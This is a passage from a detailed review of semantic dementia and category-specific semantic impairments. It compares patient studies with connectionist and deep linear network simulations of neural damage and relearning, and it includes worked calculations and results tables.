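| Features wrongly added to drawings | More for animals | More for animals | Mostly more for artefacts |
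| Features left out of drawings | No clear difference | More for artefacts | More for artefacts |

The naming result is the strongest evidence against the theory. If damage shifts a pattern to a neighbouring one, the network should call a swan a chicken, but the rebuilt network was more likely to give an animal the name of an artefact. Changing the activity threshold for counting a name as an answer did not make the errors any more like the patients'. So cutting connections can move a pattern beyond its near neighbours, even when similar things have similar patterns.

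Guest and Cooper doubt that they made a mistake, since their network worked before it was damaged. They think the difference may come from details of the learning method, the order of the training examples or the random starting weights. Rogers and colleagues lesioned their trained network many times, which shows that the results do not depend on which connections are lost, but not that a second network trained from different starting weights would break down in the same way. Guest and Cooper recommend reporting results from several trained networks. In a more general article two years later, *Implementations are not specifications*, Cooper and Guest warn against confusing a working program with the theory it is supposed to express.

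Guest and Cooper did not repeat the matching test or report whether shared features outlasted distinctive ones, so their rebuild does not overturn the original network's results on either. The patients' own results, including those on the prediction about fruit, do not depend on the network.

### Explaining the reversal without a network

Healthy people do best with "bird", but people with severe dementia do better with "animal". In Rogers and Patterson's network account, the pattern for a canary enters the region of animals before it reaches the smaller region of birds. Once the pattern is in the bird region, the name "bird" gains strength faster than "animal" does. Birds have similar patterns, so learning to name one helps with the others, whereas learning to call a dog an animal helps little with a canary. The name "canary" competes with the names of other birds. Hurrying a person stops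 the process while "animal" is still stronger than "bird". Damage can push the pattern out of the bird region but leave it in the animal region.

Close and Pothos use none of these mechanisms. They treat things as points in a space, with similar things close together, and measure how much a grouping shortens a description of which pairs are more alike than others. A grouping helps if things in the same group are more alike than things in different groups. Many such comparisons follow from broad groups, but many of them are wrong, while the few that follow from narrow groups are usually right. In one example, a middle level of grouping cut the description to 69% of its original length, compared with 88% for narrower groups and 93% for broader ones. Close and Pothos identify this middle level with the basic level.

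To imitate dementia, the researchers generated 50 random sets of 12 points for which the best grouping had six clusters, and then moved the points at random. The best grouping then had an average of 4.86 clusters with shifts of up to 5% of the range, 4.34 with shifts of up to 15%, and 3.82 with shifts of up to 30%. To imitate hurried people, they described each point by ten properties and then removed some of them. Removing seven reduced the average from six clusters to 4.10, so losing information favoured broader groups in both cases.

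Timothy Rogers pointed out, as Close and Pothos acknowledge in a footnote, that fewer clusters need not mean more general categories, since a broad group of dogs and cars would be nonsense. Close and Pothos therefore measured how often the old and new groupings agreed about whether two points belonged together. After the smallest shifts, the groupings agreed on 88% of pairs, compared with 66% for random groupings with the same number of clusters. After the largest shifts, the figures were 72% and 62%, so the new groups still made some sense, but their advantage over random ones was much smaller.

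Another problem is that Close and Pothos used only sets that started with six clusters. If random sets usually have about four, almost any disturbance would reduce the number towards four, whether or not it imitated dementia. Repeating the analysis on unselected sets would show how much of the decline comes from this selection.

They acknowledge that their theory is less detailed than the network. It does not predict how likely a particular answer is, and nothing in it corresponds to the part of the brain that the disease attacks. But it predicts that a general category will be fragile if its members have little in common. The patients' trouble with fruit fits this prediction, since "living thing" covers both bananas and dogs.

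### Architecture, training patterns and output

The result depends on all knowledge passing through the same semantic units. McClelland and colleagues contrast this design with a network that has a separate unit for every combination of a thing and a type of question, such as what a canary can do. That network would not learn which properties tend to occur together across things. Damage would not make it confuse the swan with similar animals, and random damage would be no more likely to remove the knowledge that a swan has a long neck than the knowledge that it has eyes. McClelland and colleagues also report that deleting whole units has effects comparable to deleting connections.

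Attractors seem less important for the basic order of loss. In the supplement to *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020) tested a smaller model, with only 16 objects, with and without the feedback connections that allow attractors to form. In every version, mild and moderate damage harmed the distinctive features of animals more than the shared ones, whether the researchers cut connections or added noise to the weights. Severe damage reversed the order. Attractors may still help to explain why the larger network produces a complete wrong answer, such as "chicken", rather than a blurred version of "swan".

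The training patterns determine which things are similar to each other. Fruit drifts towards artefacts because the researchers built in the resemblance they had found in people's drawings. The patterns also differ in how many features they have. In objects that Guest and colleagues generated from the 2004 templates, a bird or mammal has about 36 active features and a tool about 24. They shuffled the features so that animals still had more features each but no longer shared more with each other. Cutting connections still harmed the naming of artefacts more than the naming of animals. A difference between two kinds of things can therefore come from the number of features alone, which matters for a 2007 extension of the model to encephalitis.

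The training also gave the network more practice at producing general answers than specific ones. Rogers and colleagues did not make some objects more familiar than others. But a property typical of all animals was on for about four times as many animals as an idiosyncratic property, and "bird" was the correct name for three objects while "swan" was correct for only one. Except for fruit, the network's naming, sorting and drawing results therefore cannot show whether general knowledge survived because it was general or because the network had practised it more.

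The rule that turns activity into an answer explains much of the silence. Every unit has a fixed bias of −2, which keeps it mostly off until it receives enough input. With the standard S-shaped function, its activity is

*a* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(2 − *s*)),

where *s* is the total weighted input from other units. A name counts as an answer only if its activity is above 0.5, which requires an input of more than 2. After training, the correct name has an activity of at least 0.95, which requires an input of about 4.9. A name that only just met this standard would disappear after losing about 60% of its input, even if it was still the most active name. Schapiro and colleagues (2013), studying damage to one or both hemispheres in simulated networks, found that damage both distorts the relevant activity and weakens it. Distortion can produce a wrong name, while weakening can leave every name below the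 threshold. The bias makes silence almost inevitable in the end, because with no connections left, every name would stay off.

Sorting has no such threshold. The network picks whichever category unit is more active, however weak both are, so it can still classify a swan as living after it stops producing any name for the bird. This difference between naming and choosing does not affect the matching test, because the network makes the same kind of choice whether the wrong picture shows a penguin or a trumpet.

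## Patients who lose one category of things

Semantic dementia usually affects knowledge of animals and of tools about equally. Other patients lose most of what they know about living things but still know about manmade ones, or the reverse. The idea that specific knowledge is lost before general knowledge predicts neither loss, because "animal" and "tool" are about equally general. The knowledge these patients lose is specific in a different sense, in that it covers a narrow subject.

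### Living things without artefacts, and the reverse

*Category Specific Semantic Impairments*, by Warrington and Shallice, describes four people recovering from herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral infection that had damaged both temporal lobes. Two of them, JBR (a 23-year-old electronics student) and SBY (a 48-year-old naval officer), spoke fluently enough to define words and describe pictures. These two saw 96 colour pictures, half of animals and plants and half of objects. JBR identified 90% of the objects and 6% of the living things, while SBY identified 75% of the objects and none of the living things. The results were similar when they heard the names instead. JBR defined a briefcase as a "small case used by students to carry papers", but all he could say about an ostrich was "unusual".

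JBR lost most of his specific knowledge of living things but kept much of his general knowledge of them. When he heard the names of living things, he could identify only 8% of them but could give the general category for 90%. He no longer knew what a daffodil was, but he knew it was a plant, as a patient with semantic dementia might. However, losing specific knowledge before general knowledge does not explain why he still knew what a briefcase was, since "briefcase" is no more general than "daffodil".

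The other two patients had trouble speaking, so they heard a name and chose among five pictures from the same category. One of them, KB, chose correctly for 45% of animals, 55% of foods and 85% of objects. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, so if a healthy person would get everything right, KB had kept about 31% of her ability with animals and 81% with objects.

The losses only roughly followed the boundary between living and nonliving things. When JBR defined words from 26 categories, he averaged over 80% on his ten best categories and under 10% on his ten worst. The worst included fruit, vegetables and trees, but also cloth, precious stones and musical instruments, while body parts were among the best.

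In *Category-Specific Naming and Comprehension Impairment*, Hillis and Caramazza (1991) gave the same 144 items to two patients with opposite losses, to test whether living things are simply harder for anyone with brain damage. JJ had had a stroke that affected his left temporal lobe and some deeper structures. PS had a head injury, with the worst damage in his left temporal lobe. Over seven sessions, JJ named 72–92% of the animals but only 7–17% of everything else. PS named 37–72% of the animals, 25–42% of the vegetables and 88–95% of the rest.

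If the animals were just harder to name, JJ should have had trouble with them too. The men's interests don't explain the difference either. PS, who had trouble with animals, hunted and watched documentaries about them, while JJ preferred carpentry and mechanics.

It is clearer that PS had lost names than that he had lost knowledge. In one test he heard a word and had to accept the right picture and reject both a related and an unrelated one, which he did for 93.5% of the animals. But he defined some animals wrongly, calling a heron "a fish", and made no such mistakes outside animals and vegetables. JJ more clearly had trouble with understanding too, since he passed the picture test for 91% of the animals but only 60% of the other things.

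### Familiarity and visual complexity

Animals are on average less familiar than man-made objects, and they often look more complex. Early studies often matched the two groups only for how common their names were. If damage mainly affects knowledge of unfamiliar or visually complex things, a patient in these studies could seem to have lost knowledge of living things in particular.

Warrington and Shallice gave two reasons to doubt that their patients did worse on animals and foods simply because these were less familiar. People rated the foods as more familiar than other things with equally common names, yet JBR identified only 20% of the food pictures, against 87% of the objects. SBY identified 13% of the animals and 60% of the objects in a set of standard drawings, and the difference remained after a statistical adjustment for familiarity and word frequency. Farah and McClelland (1991),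 in *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment*, describe an analysis of two head-injured patients that also adjusted for visual complexity, similarity to other objects and how specific the name was. Whether a thing was living still helped to predict whether the patients would recognise it.

Other results support the objection. Marques, Raposo and Almeida tested several measures of visual structure, along with familiarity and the living–nonliving distinction. Only one of these, which they call the variability of the representation, significantly predicted patients' performance. An apparent loss of knowledge about living things can therefore result from how those things look, so each case needs its own controls.

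### Three theories

Caramazza and Shelton (1998), in *Domain-Specific Knowledge Systems in the Brain*, propose that evolution has given people separate systems for knowledge of animate and inanimate things, each with its own neural mechanisms. Damage to one system could then spare the other, as in JJ. The theory also fits patients who have lost knowledge of living things but know as much about how these things look as about what they do. Lambon Ralph, Patterson and colleagues (2003), in *Semantic Dementia with Category Specificity*, list seven studies of such patients, but object that the theory does little more than redescribe the deficits, since it gives no independent way to predict which domain a patient will lose. The theory also does not explain why JBR had trouble with cloth and precious stones.

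Warrington and Shallice's own theory does explain this. People tell a lion from a leopard by its appearance, but chalk from a crayon mainly by its use. People who lose visual knowledge should therefore have most trouble with living things, and also with cloth and precious stones, which people distinguish by colour or texture. Warrington and Shallice acknowledge that musical instruments remain an anomaly. A bigger problem is that these patients have often lost non-visual facts about animals too. One patient could identify only 58% of animals from descriptions that healthy people had rated as easy, such as "king of the jungle".

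Farah and McClelland answered this objection with a network that has visual and functional units but no separate parts for living and nonliving things. They based the number of each kind of unit per item on dictionary definitions, in which 42 students underlined words describing either a thing's appearance or what it does or is for. Active units help activate one another. Living things are represented mostly by visual units, so when those are damaged, the few functional units may get too little input to become active, even though they are intact. The network then fails on what a living thing does as well as on how it looks. Damage to the functional units mainly harms knowledge of artefacts.

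Semantic dementia is hard to reconcile with this account. When six patients in the 2003 study defined words, they gave only 16% as many sensory features as healthy people, but 50% as many functional ones. Yet five of the six had no consistent extra difficulty with living things, so poor visual knowledge is not enough to produce the deficit.

A third theory is based on which features occur together. Things with fur usually also have legs, eyes and a tail, while the features of artefacts are less closely correlated. Devlin, Gonnerman and colleagues (1998), in *Category-specific semantic deficits in focal and widespread brain damage*, built this difference into a network. When damage is mild, correlated features can make up for each other's loss, so knowledge of living things holds up better than knowledge of artefacts. When damage is severe, too few features remain to support one another, and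 knowledge of living things declines sharply. This could explain why Alzheimer's disease, which causes widespread, patchy damage, can produce either deficit. Gonnerman, Andersen and colleagues (1997) interpret the two deficits as different points in the same decline.

The theory predicts that which category is more vulnerable will change as the disease progresses. A rival theory, also based on correlated features, predicts the opposite sequence. It assumes that the correlated features of animals are mostly ones all animals share, such as eyes and ears, which don't help tell one animal from another. Knowledge of living things should then be impaired first, but hold up relatively better when damage is severe.

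### KH, an exception within semantic dementia

About 40 people with semantic dementia took the same tests of 64 items at a Cambridge clinic over a decade. Only one, KH, clearly did better with artefacts than with living things. Over a year, KH's score for naming artefacts fell from 91% to 81%, while the score for naming living things fell from 75% to 50%. KH's score for matching words to pictures fell from 100% to 97% for artefacts and from 94% to 63% for living things.

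Lambon Ralph and colleagues used 221 pictures to compare KH with five other patients with mild to moderate semantic dementia. They adjusted for seven other properties, including familiarity, visual complexity and the age at which people learn the name. Before the adjustment, three of the six patients matched fewer living than nonliving things correctly. Afterwards, the difference remained only for KH. In naming, it remained for KH and one other patient, who had shown no difference in matching.

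KH's case does not fit the theories well. KH's knowledge of visual features was no worse than the other patients'. Severity does not explain the deficit either, since neither milder nor more severe cases showed the same pattern. KH's brain had wasted more on the right than on the left, but the same was true of another patient who did not have the deficit. The side of the damage may still matter for other kinds of knowledge. Gainotti, in *Differential aspects of familiar people recognition disorders in right and left variants*, argues that the way patients lose knowledge of familiar people fits poorly with a single semantic hub.

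Lambon Ralph and colleagues suggest that KH may have known less about animals before the illness. Networks retain well-practised knowledge better after damage, so equal damage could cause unequal losses. Among 18 patients who had taken carefully controlled tests, KH was the only one reliably worse with living things, and one other had a small but lasting difference in the opposite direction. One would expect such a spread if people differ in what they know. But nobody measured KH's knowledge before the illness, so this explanation is untested.

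### Two diseases and two ways to damage a network

Encephalitis and semantic dementia both mainly damage the front of the temporal lobes, but encephalitis often causes a category-specific loss and semantic dementia hardly ever does. In *Neural basis of category-specific semantic deficits for living things*, Lambon Ralph, Lowe and Rogers (2007) asked whether a difference in the kind of damage might explain this. They compared seven patients with each disease. Average scores on a word–picture matching test were similar, at 90% for encephalitis and 86% for semantic dementia.

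The naming tests compared animals and artefacts of equal familiarity. These are the average scores:

| Naming test | Encephalitis, animals | Encephalitis, artefacts | Semantic dementia, animals | Semantic dementia, artefacts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary names, 16 pairs | 72% | 93% | 48% | 44% |
| Ordinary names, 30 pairs | 61% | 83% | 45% | 40% |
| Specific names, 28 photographs | 28% | 34% | 26% | 27% |

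On the 30 pairs, six of the seven encephalitis patients were reliably worse with animals. Only four patients with semantic dementia took this test. None was reliably worse with animals, and one was reliably better.

The researchers then extended the hub model of semantic dementia. They trained a network on 30 living things and 30 artefacts, with each group divided into six basic categories of five items. Every item had a general name and a basic-level name, and some also had a specific name. The basic categories of living things, such as birds and dogs, overlapped, while those of artefacts, such as cars and boats, were further apart.

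To imitate semantic dementia, they randomly removed connections to, from and within the semantic layer. To imitate encephalitis, they kept all these connections but added a random positive or negative number to each weight. Suppose a unit normally receives a total input *s*. If the activity reaching it stays the same, removing a share *p* of its connections leaves an average input of

(1 − *p*)*s*.

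Adding noise with an average of zero leaves the average input at *s*, but makes the actual input less predictable as the noise increases. Noise therefore distorts the signal without weakening it, whereas removing connections does both. At the highest level, the noise ranged from −1.45 to 1.45, with a standard deviation of about 0.84, almost as large as that of the trained weights (0.93).

When noise was added, the network named animals less accurately than artefacts, because an animal's pattern could easily drift into a neighbouring category, while an artefact's pattern had no other category close by.

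After connections were removed, the network made about as many errors with animals as with artefacts, because two effects roughly cancelled out. Animals were still easier to confuse, but because they were similar, they also formed a broad attractor that could pull even a weak pattern into roughly the right region. Artefacts had no such attractor, so a weak pattern often activated no name at all.

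Lambon Ralph and colleagues chose noise because they expected it to produce the encephalitis pattern, so this result alone is weak evidence. They adjusted the amount of damage only to match the patients' word–picture matching scores, then tested three predictions. The first was that patients with semantic dementia would name fewer things than encephalitis patients with equal comprehension. They did, although this was already visible in the data. The second was that encephalitis patients would more often call a fox a dog, while those with semantic dementia would more often say "animal" or nothing. This was also true when they compared the four encephalitis patients who were worst at naming with the four semantic dementia patients who were best at it.

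The third prediction concerned specific names, such as the breed of a dog or the make of a car. Breeds resemble each other closely, and so do makes. If encephalitis patients mainly have trouble telling similar things apart, their extra difficulty with animals should therefore shrink when they have to give specific names. The gap between animals and artefacts was 22 percentage points on the 30 pairs, but with specific names it was only 6 points and no longer statistically reliable. Lambon Ralph and colleagues conclude that these patients "do not really have a category-specific impairment at all".

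The averages make the evidence for that conclusion look stronger than it is. Each patient was asked to name only 14 animals and 14 artefacts at the specific level, so a gap of 6 percentage points is less than one item. Five of the seven encephalitis patients still scored lower with animals, while one scored the same and one scored higher. Low overall scores also left less room for a gap, although the patient who scored highest named half of the animals and half of the artefacts.

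The result helps with a problem from the earlier network studies, where shuffling features showed that a category difference can arise just because one category has more features. An animal has the same number of features whether the network has to call it "dog" or "poodle", so the number of features alone gives no obvious reason for the gap to shrink at the specific level. Similarity between the possible answers explains the smaller gap better.

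Within each domain, both groups did much better with ordinary names than with specific ones. Patients can therefore lose one domain more than another and still lose specific names first, although the specific names were probably also rarer.

### Damage followed by relearning

The 2007 simulations did not include relearning, but the researchers suggested that it might explain why encephalitis acts like noise. Semantic dementia keeps getting worse, while encephalitis strikes quickly and is followed by a long recovery. The encephalitis patients took the tests at least 18 months after leaving hospital. By then, their brains might have learned to send strong signals again, but inaccurate ones.

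Chen, Lambon Ralph and Rogers (2017), in *A unified model of human semantic knowledge and its disorders*, tested a version of this idea. They based the layout of a network on 49 brain-imaging studies and on scans of the connections in 24 people's brains. Separate layers represented what things look like, the words for them, what they are for and how people handle them. They imitated semantic dementia by removing connections of the hub and testing the network without further training. They imitated encephalitis by damaging it in the same way and then retraining it.

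Without retraining, the damaged network was equally impaired on animals and artefacts, but after retraining it was worse at naming animals. The intact layers for function and handling had helped it relearn artefacts, which have many features of these kinds. Animals had fewer of them, and their similar patterns made it hard for the damaged hub to relearn the differences between them.

The same network also lost knowledge of artefacts when the researchers cut connections within and between the layer for function and a neighbouring layer. Patients who had tumour surgery in the corresponding part of the brain have a similar, modest deficit. JJ's deficit is harder to explain with this network, because he lost knowledge of fruit and vegetables as well as furniture and clothing, and the network was trained only on animals and artefacts.

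The network can also lose its knowledge of animals without relearning. In *Précis of White matter connectivity explains category-specific brain activation and impairment*, Chen produced this deficit by cutting only certain connections between the hub and a visual area. We therefore cannot tell from the deficit alone whether relearning caused it.

Chen and colleagues tested a more distinctive prediction of the relearning account. In their simulations, relearning widened the gap in performance between artefacts and animals when the damage was severe, but narrowed it when the damage was mild. They then found the same interaction between severity and relearning in 19 published cases of encephalitis with category-specific impairment, using time since the illness as a measure of relearning. This supports the account, but time is only a rough measure of how much someone has relearned. The analysis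 also included only patients with a category-specific impairment, so it cannot show how often recovery from encephalitis leads to one.

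## A linear network that loses neurons and relearns

People live with semantic dementia for years and keep seeing birds and hearing their names, so they may relearn some of what they have lost while the disease takes away more. In the simulations of semantic dementia described so far, researchers damaged a network and then tested it without further training, which left out any relearning. Jarvis, Klar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting the Role of Relearning in Semantic Dementia* that relearning causes patients to lose specific knowledge before general knowledge. On their account, losing neurons harms both kinds of knowledge, and relearning between losses then restores mainly the general knowledge.

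This test of the idea uses a linear network, which is simple enough that most of its behaviour can be worked out with a little algebra. Here, a feature is specific if it belongs to a single item at the bottom of a hierarchy, and general if it belongs to many items. As in the hub model, the general features are also more frequent.

### Why broad distinctions come first

The argument builds on a theory of how such networks learn in the first place. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, analysed a deep linear network. "Linear" means that each unit passes on a weighted sum of its inputs, with no threshold or S-shaped curve. "Deep" means that a hidden layer lies between input and output. The input *x* identifies an item, and the output gives a number for each feature, which is

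*ŷ* = *W*²*W*¹*x*,

where *W*¹ and *W*² are the weights into and out of the hidden layer (the raised numbers are labels, not powers). A network with one set of weights could produce exactly the same outputs. What the hidden layer changes is the course of learning.

Saxe and colleagues simulated the network on a table of four items and seven features, scaled by a constant:

| Feature | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
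| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Any table like this is a sum of simpler patterns, each linking one way of dividing up the items to the features that go with it. Here the first pattern is the same for all four items. The second distinguishes the animals from the plants, the third the canary from the salmon, and the fourth the oak from the rose. Each pattern has a strength, called its singular value, and the square of that value is how much of the table the pattern accounts for.

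We can find the squares of the singular values by counting shared features. Each item has three features and shares two of them with its partner and one with each item in the other category. For the pattern that treats all items alike, we add these numbers and get 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7. For the pattern that separates animals from plants, we subtract the numbers for the other category and get 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. For the two patterns that separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose, we subtract the partner's number and get 3 − 2 = 1 each time. The singular values are therefore √7, √3, 1 and 1, or about 2.65, 1.73, 1 and 1. Their squares add up to 12, which is the number of ones in the table.

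If the network starts with very small weights and learns gradually, it learns each pattern separately. The strength *a* of a pattern in the network grows towards its singular value *s* according to

τ d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*),

where τ is a constant that depends on the learning rate. The factor (*s* − *a*) is the error that remains. The factor *a* is there because corrections to one set of weights have to pass through the other set, so a pattern that the network has hardly begun to learn grows slowly at first. The time needed to learn a pattern is roughly

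*t* = (τ/*s*) ln(*s*/ε),

where ε is both the starting strength and the distance from full strength at which learning counts as complete. With ε = 0.0001, the four patterns take 3.8, 5.6, 9.2 and 9.2 units of τ. In a network without a hidden layer, the factor *a* is missing and the times are 10.2, 9.8, 9.2 and 9.2. That network learns everything at about the same time, so the order depends on the hidden layer as well as on the data.

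Between about 5.6 and 9.2 units of time, the deep network has learned to distinguish animals from plants but not the canary from the salmon. During this period, it gives both animals a value of about one half for flying. The salmon's value rises from zero and later falls back to zero, although no training example showed a flying salmon. Saxe and colleagues compare these temporary errors to children's false beliefs, such as the belief that worms have bones.

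Saxe and colleagues also found this order in features generated by passing them down a branching tree, with a small chance of change at every branch, much as traits pass down in evolution. In such data, broader distinctions always have larger singular values, and the time needed to learn a level of the tree grows roughly with the square root of the number of branches at that level. In other data, distinctions at a middle level, between basic categories, can have the largest singular values if the features of one category are usually absent from the others. The network learns the strongest patterns first, and these are often but not always the broadest.

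### The example after damage

Saxe and colleagues did not damage their network, and they listed dementia among the phenomena that require complex nonlinear processing. The calculations below illustrate what damage would do to the four-item example and are not experimental results.

Each hidden unit adds its own small table of numbers to the output, and the trained network's output is the sum of these tables. Suppose the network has *N* hidden units and only *m* of them, chosen at random, survive. On average, what remains is

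(*m*/*N*) × the original table.

Deleting half of the units at random lowers the network's outputs for "grows", "moves" and "flies" for the canary from 1 to an average of 0.5. However the knowledge is distributed among the units, random deletion weakens features at every level of the hierarchy, from general to specific, by the same proportion on average.

Now suppose that two units survive and the network trains again on the original table. Two units can carry only two patterns, and the squared error is smallest if these are the two with the largest singular values. Retraining that continues until the error stops falling should therefore keep "everything grows" and the difference between animals and plants, and give up the differences within each pair. With one unit left, only the first pattern survives. The table shows the outputs for a network that began with four hidden units:

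| State of the network | Canary grows | Canary moves | Canary flies | Salmon flies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intact | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two units deleted, no retraining (average) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Two units left, retrained | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One unit left, retrained | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Retraining makes the category features exact again but averages the item features over each pair. The network's output for the canary's flying is no better than it was without retraining, and the salmon now also gets half the full value for flying. DC made a similar mistake in drawing a swan with four legs. As more items merge, the average for each specific feature shrinks, until only the general features are large enough to show in an answer.

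With two units left, the retrained network can tell animals from plants but not a canary from a salmon, which was also true at one stage of its original training. A new network learns strong patterns first, and a network that loses units and relearns keeps those patterns longest. This gives a mechanism for Warrington's idea that the disease reverses the order of learning, and it does not require memory to be organized as a tree.

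However, the network can lose one fact and keep another that is equally specific. With three units left, it can hold only one of the two weakest patterns, which have the same singular value. It may keep the difference between the canary and the salmon and lose the difference between the oak and the rose, or the reverse.

Frequency can decide such cases, and it also changes the kind of error. Suppose the canary and the oak appear twice as often as the salmon and the rose during retraining. With two units left, the best the network can do is give the salmon 0.61 for flying and only 0.25 for swimming. The rarer animal takes on the features of the more common one, much as JL came to call every land animal a cat, a dog or a horse.

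### The experiment

Jarvis and colleagues trained a linear network to produce the features of items in a hierarchy with at least four levels. They then deleted some hidden units, retrained the network for a set number of epochs (passes through the training data), and repeated these two steps until no hidden units were left. They compared retraining for 200 epochs after each deletion with no retraining. They repeated the comparison with a ReLU hidden layer, in which each unit passes on positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The output layer remained linear.

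Level 1 holds the most general features and level 4 the most specific. The errors are percentages relative to a naive model, which makes the levels comparable:

| Hidden layer | Retraining after each deletion | Level 1 error | Level 4 error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | None | 58.25% | 79.88% |
| Linear | 200 epochs | 0% | 62.5% |
| ReLU | None | 51.5% | 84.5% |
| ReLU | 200 epochs | 2.75% | 62.5% |

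Retraining removed all of the linear network's error on the most general features but only about a fifth of its error on the most specific ones. In the ReLU network, it removed 95% of the error on the most general features and 26% on the most specific. At least on this measure, relearning restored some specific knowledge, but far less than it restored general knowledge.

The theory may explain why both retrained networks ended at exactly 62.5%. A tree that splits in two at each step has one group at the first level and eight single items at the fourth. Three hidden units could represent three of its eight patterns, leaving a squared error on the item features that is five eighths, or 62.5%, of the error of a network that outputs only zeros. A ReLU layer could not do better, because three units still contribute only three patterns to the output. If so, the figure depends on how many units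 were left and would change with further deletions.

Specific features suffered more than general ones before any relearning took place. The level 4 error was 22 percentage points higher than the level 1 error in the linear network and 33 points higher in the ReLU network. Jarvis and colleagues describe the network without relearning as losing information at all levels of the hierarchy at once, and it did lose much of its general knowledge as well as its specific knowledge.

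The averages in the worked example leave out one reason this could happen. Any single lesion also makes the patterns leak into one another, and a leak from a strong pattern into a weak one does proportionally more harm than the reverse. Suppose the trained network has mixed its patterns randomly across the hidden units, as networks with small starting weights tend to do. If the four-item network then loses 8 of 16 hidden units, its average squared error is about 30% of the original signal for "grows" and 33% for the item features. If it has only four units and loses two, the figures are 41% and 54%. Random deletion therefore harms specific features more than general ones, slightly in a large network and considerably in a very small one.

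The claim that relearning is necessary for the order is therefore too strong even for this network. Relearning turned a moderate difference between the levels into an extreme one. Without it, the network's error was 58% on general knowledge and 80% on specific knowledge, and with it, the errors were 0% and 62.5%. Only the second result resembles early semantic dementia, in which patients have lost many specific facts but almost no general ones.

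In another condition, Jarvis and colleagues showed the network every second item twice as often as the others during relearning. The network forgot the features of the less frequent items faster and replaced them with those of the more frequent ones. They call this a prototyping effect and link it to the patients' better performance with typical things. But they varied how often the items appeared, so the result concerns familiarity more directly than typicality.

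### Linear outputs, few units and perfect lessons

The need for relearning depends largely on the linear output. The nonlinear hub model of 2004 lost specific features first without any retraining. Its S-shaped output units could lose some input with little effect, whereas any loss of input directly changes a linear output. Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge this limit by claiming that relearning is necessary only "in the absence of output non-linearities". They prefer linear outputs because graded values are easier to compare with tasks such as drawing or choosing a picture. But a patient who names a bird has to settle on one word, so naming must involve some kind of threshold or competition.

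The size of the hierarchy also matters. In the four-item example, a network with 16 hidden units could lose 12 of them and still relearn the whole table, because four units are enough for four patterns. The network permanently loses specific knowledge only when it has fewer units than distinctions to represent. A person knows many thousands of things, and it is unknown whether the surviving neurons in the temporal lobes are too few to represent them. Saxe and colleagues also warn that the formulas for the speed of learning do not apply if a network already has substantial knowledge when learning begins, as it does after damage.

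The retraining was also unusually favourable, because after every deletion the network trained again on the whole data set, with the correct features for each item. A patient, by contrast, meets some things daily and others once a year, and seldom hears anyone list the features of those things. People with advanced disease may also learn from their own mistakes, for example by calling a sheep a dog and remembering it as one.

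Basic categories such as "bird" pose another problem. Saxe and colleagues show that large singular values for these categories could explain why healthy people do best with "bird". But a network that keeps its strongest patterns should then retain "bird" longer than "animal", unlike patients with severe dementia. The advantage of "bird" may come from naming rather than from the features themselves, which would resolve the conflict. Saxe and colleagues point out that the advantage appears mostly in naming tasks, and that people use some names more often than others.

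### Do patients relearn?

The hypothesis can only be right if people with semantic dementia can relearn some of what they have lost. *(What) can patients with semantic dementia learn?* (Shebani and Patterson, 2024) reviews studies in which researchers taught patients names they had lost. It concludes that patients can relearn words and concepts with regular, prolonged practice. The gains tend to shrink when the practice stops, and they often do not carry over to other examples of the same thing.

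*Vocabulary relearning in semantic dementia* (Hoffman, Clarke and colleagues, 2015) shows how much this varies with severity. The study used 75 drawings that each of three patients had twice failed to name. The patients practised 50 of the names for about 20 minutes a day, five days a week, for three weeks. Two of them, MB and JW, could name almost all of the practised drawings by the start of the third week, and kept many of the names over the following months. MT, the most impaired, could name only about a quarter and had lost them all a week later. None of the three improved on the 25 unpractised drawings. Across the follow-up sessions, MB named none of them in 100 attempts, JW one in 100 and MT none in 50.

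The errors in the second experiment are more like the linear network's. MB and JW practised naming photographs, and the researchers later showed them similar objects with different names. JW wrongly used a practised name for only about 10–20% of these. MB did so more often, especially when she had practised with three different photographs of each object instead of one. After the training, she also used practised names for five objects that she had previously named correctly. Relearning some names had overwritten her knowledge of the names of similar objects, as happens in the retrained network when it has too few units to keep similar items apart. JW, who understood words and pictures better than MB, tended to improve on the similar objects.

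Two patients are not enough to establish a link between remaining knowledge and this kind of error, and the patients may have relearned the names outside the damaged part of the brain. The hippocampus, which the disease affects much less, records individual experiences quickly and keeps them separate. A patient could use it to memorise which word goes with which picture without regaining much of the concept, which would explain why the names so often fail to transfer to new pictures. In *Relearning in semantic dementia*, Mayberry, Sage and colleagues argue that the damaged cortex also contributes. Names that spread to the wrong objects are a sign of this, because a system that stores each experience separately should instead fail to extend a name to new examples of the right object.

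Naming therapy is also a poor model of the relearning that Jarvis and colleagues propose, because it drills specific names, while their hypothesis requires everyday experience to restore general knowledge. It is unclear whether therapy improves names that patients haven't practised. *Language training for oral and written naming impairment in primary progressive aphasia*, a review of naming therapies, includes one study of seven patients that reported benefits for untrained items and another of four patients that found none. The therapy studies show that many patients can relearn, but not that relearning explains why they forget "robin" before "animal".

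Jarvis and colleagues also cite the 2007 study of encephalitis as establishing a similar role for relearning, but that study's simulations included no relearning.

A more direct test would disrupt the temporal lobe too briefly for any relearning. Shimotake, Matsumoto and colleagues (2014) did this in *Direct Exploration of the Role of the Ventral Anterior Temporal Lobe*, with patients who had electrodes on the surface of the brain before surgery. In one experiment, two patients named pictures during three seconds of electrical stimulation. At the highest intensity, both became slower and less accurate. One called a raccoon a koala and a sheep a deer, and all of this patient's wrong names were close in meaning to the right ones. The other mostly gave no name. Both kinds of error are typical of semantic dementia, and neither can have needed months of relearning. But the researchers did not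 test whether the patients still knew that a raccoon was an animal, and a current that disturbs neurons is more like adding noise to a network than deleting its units.

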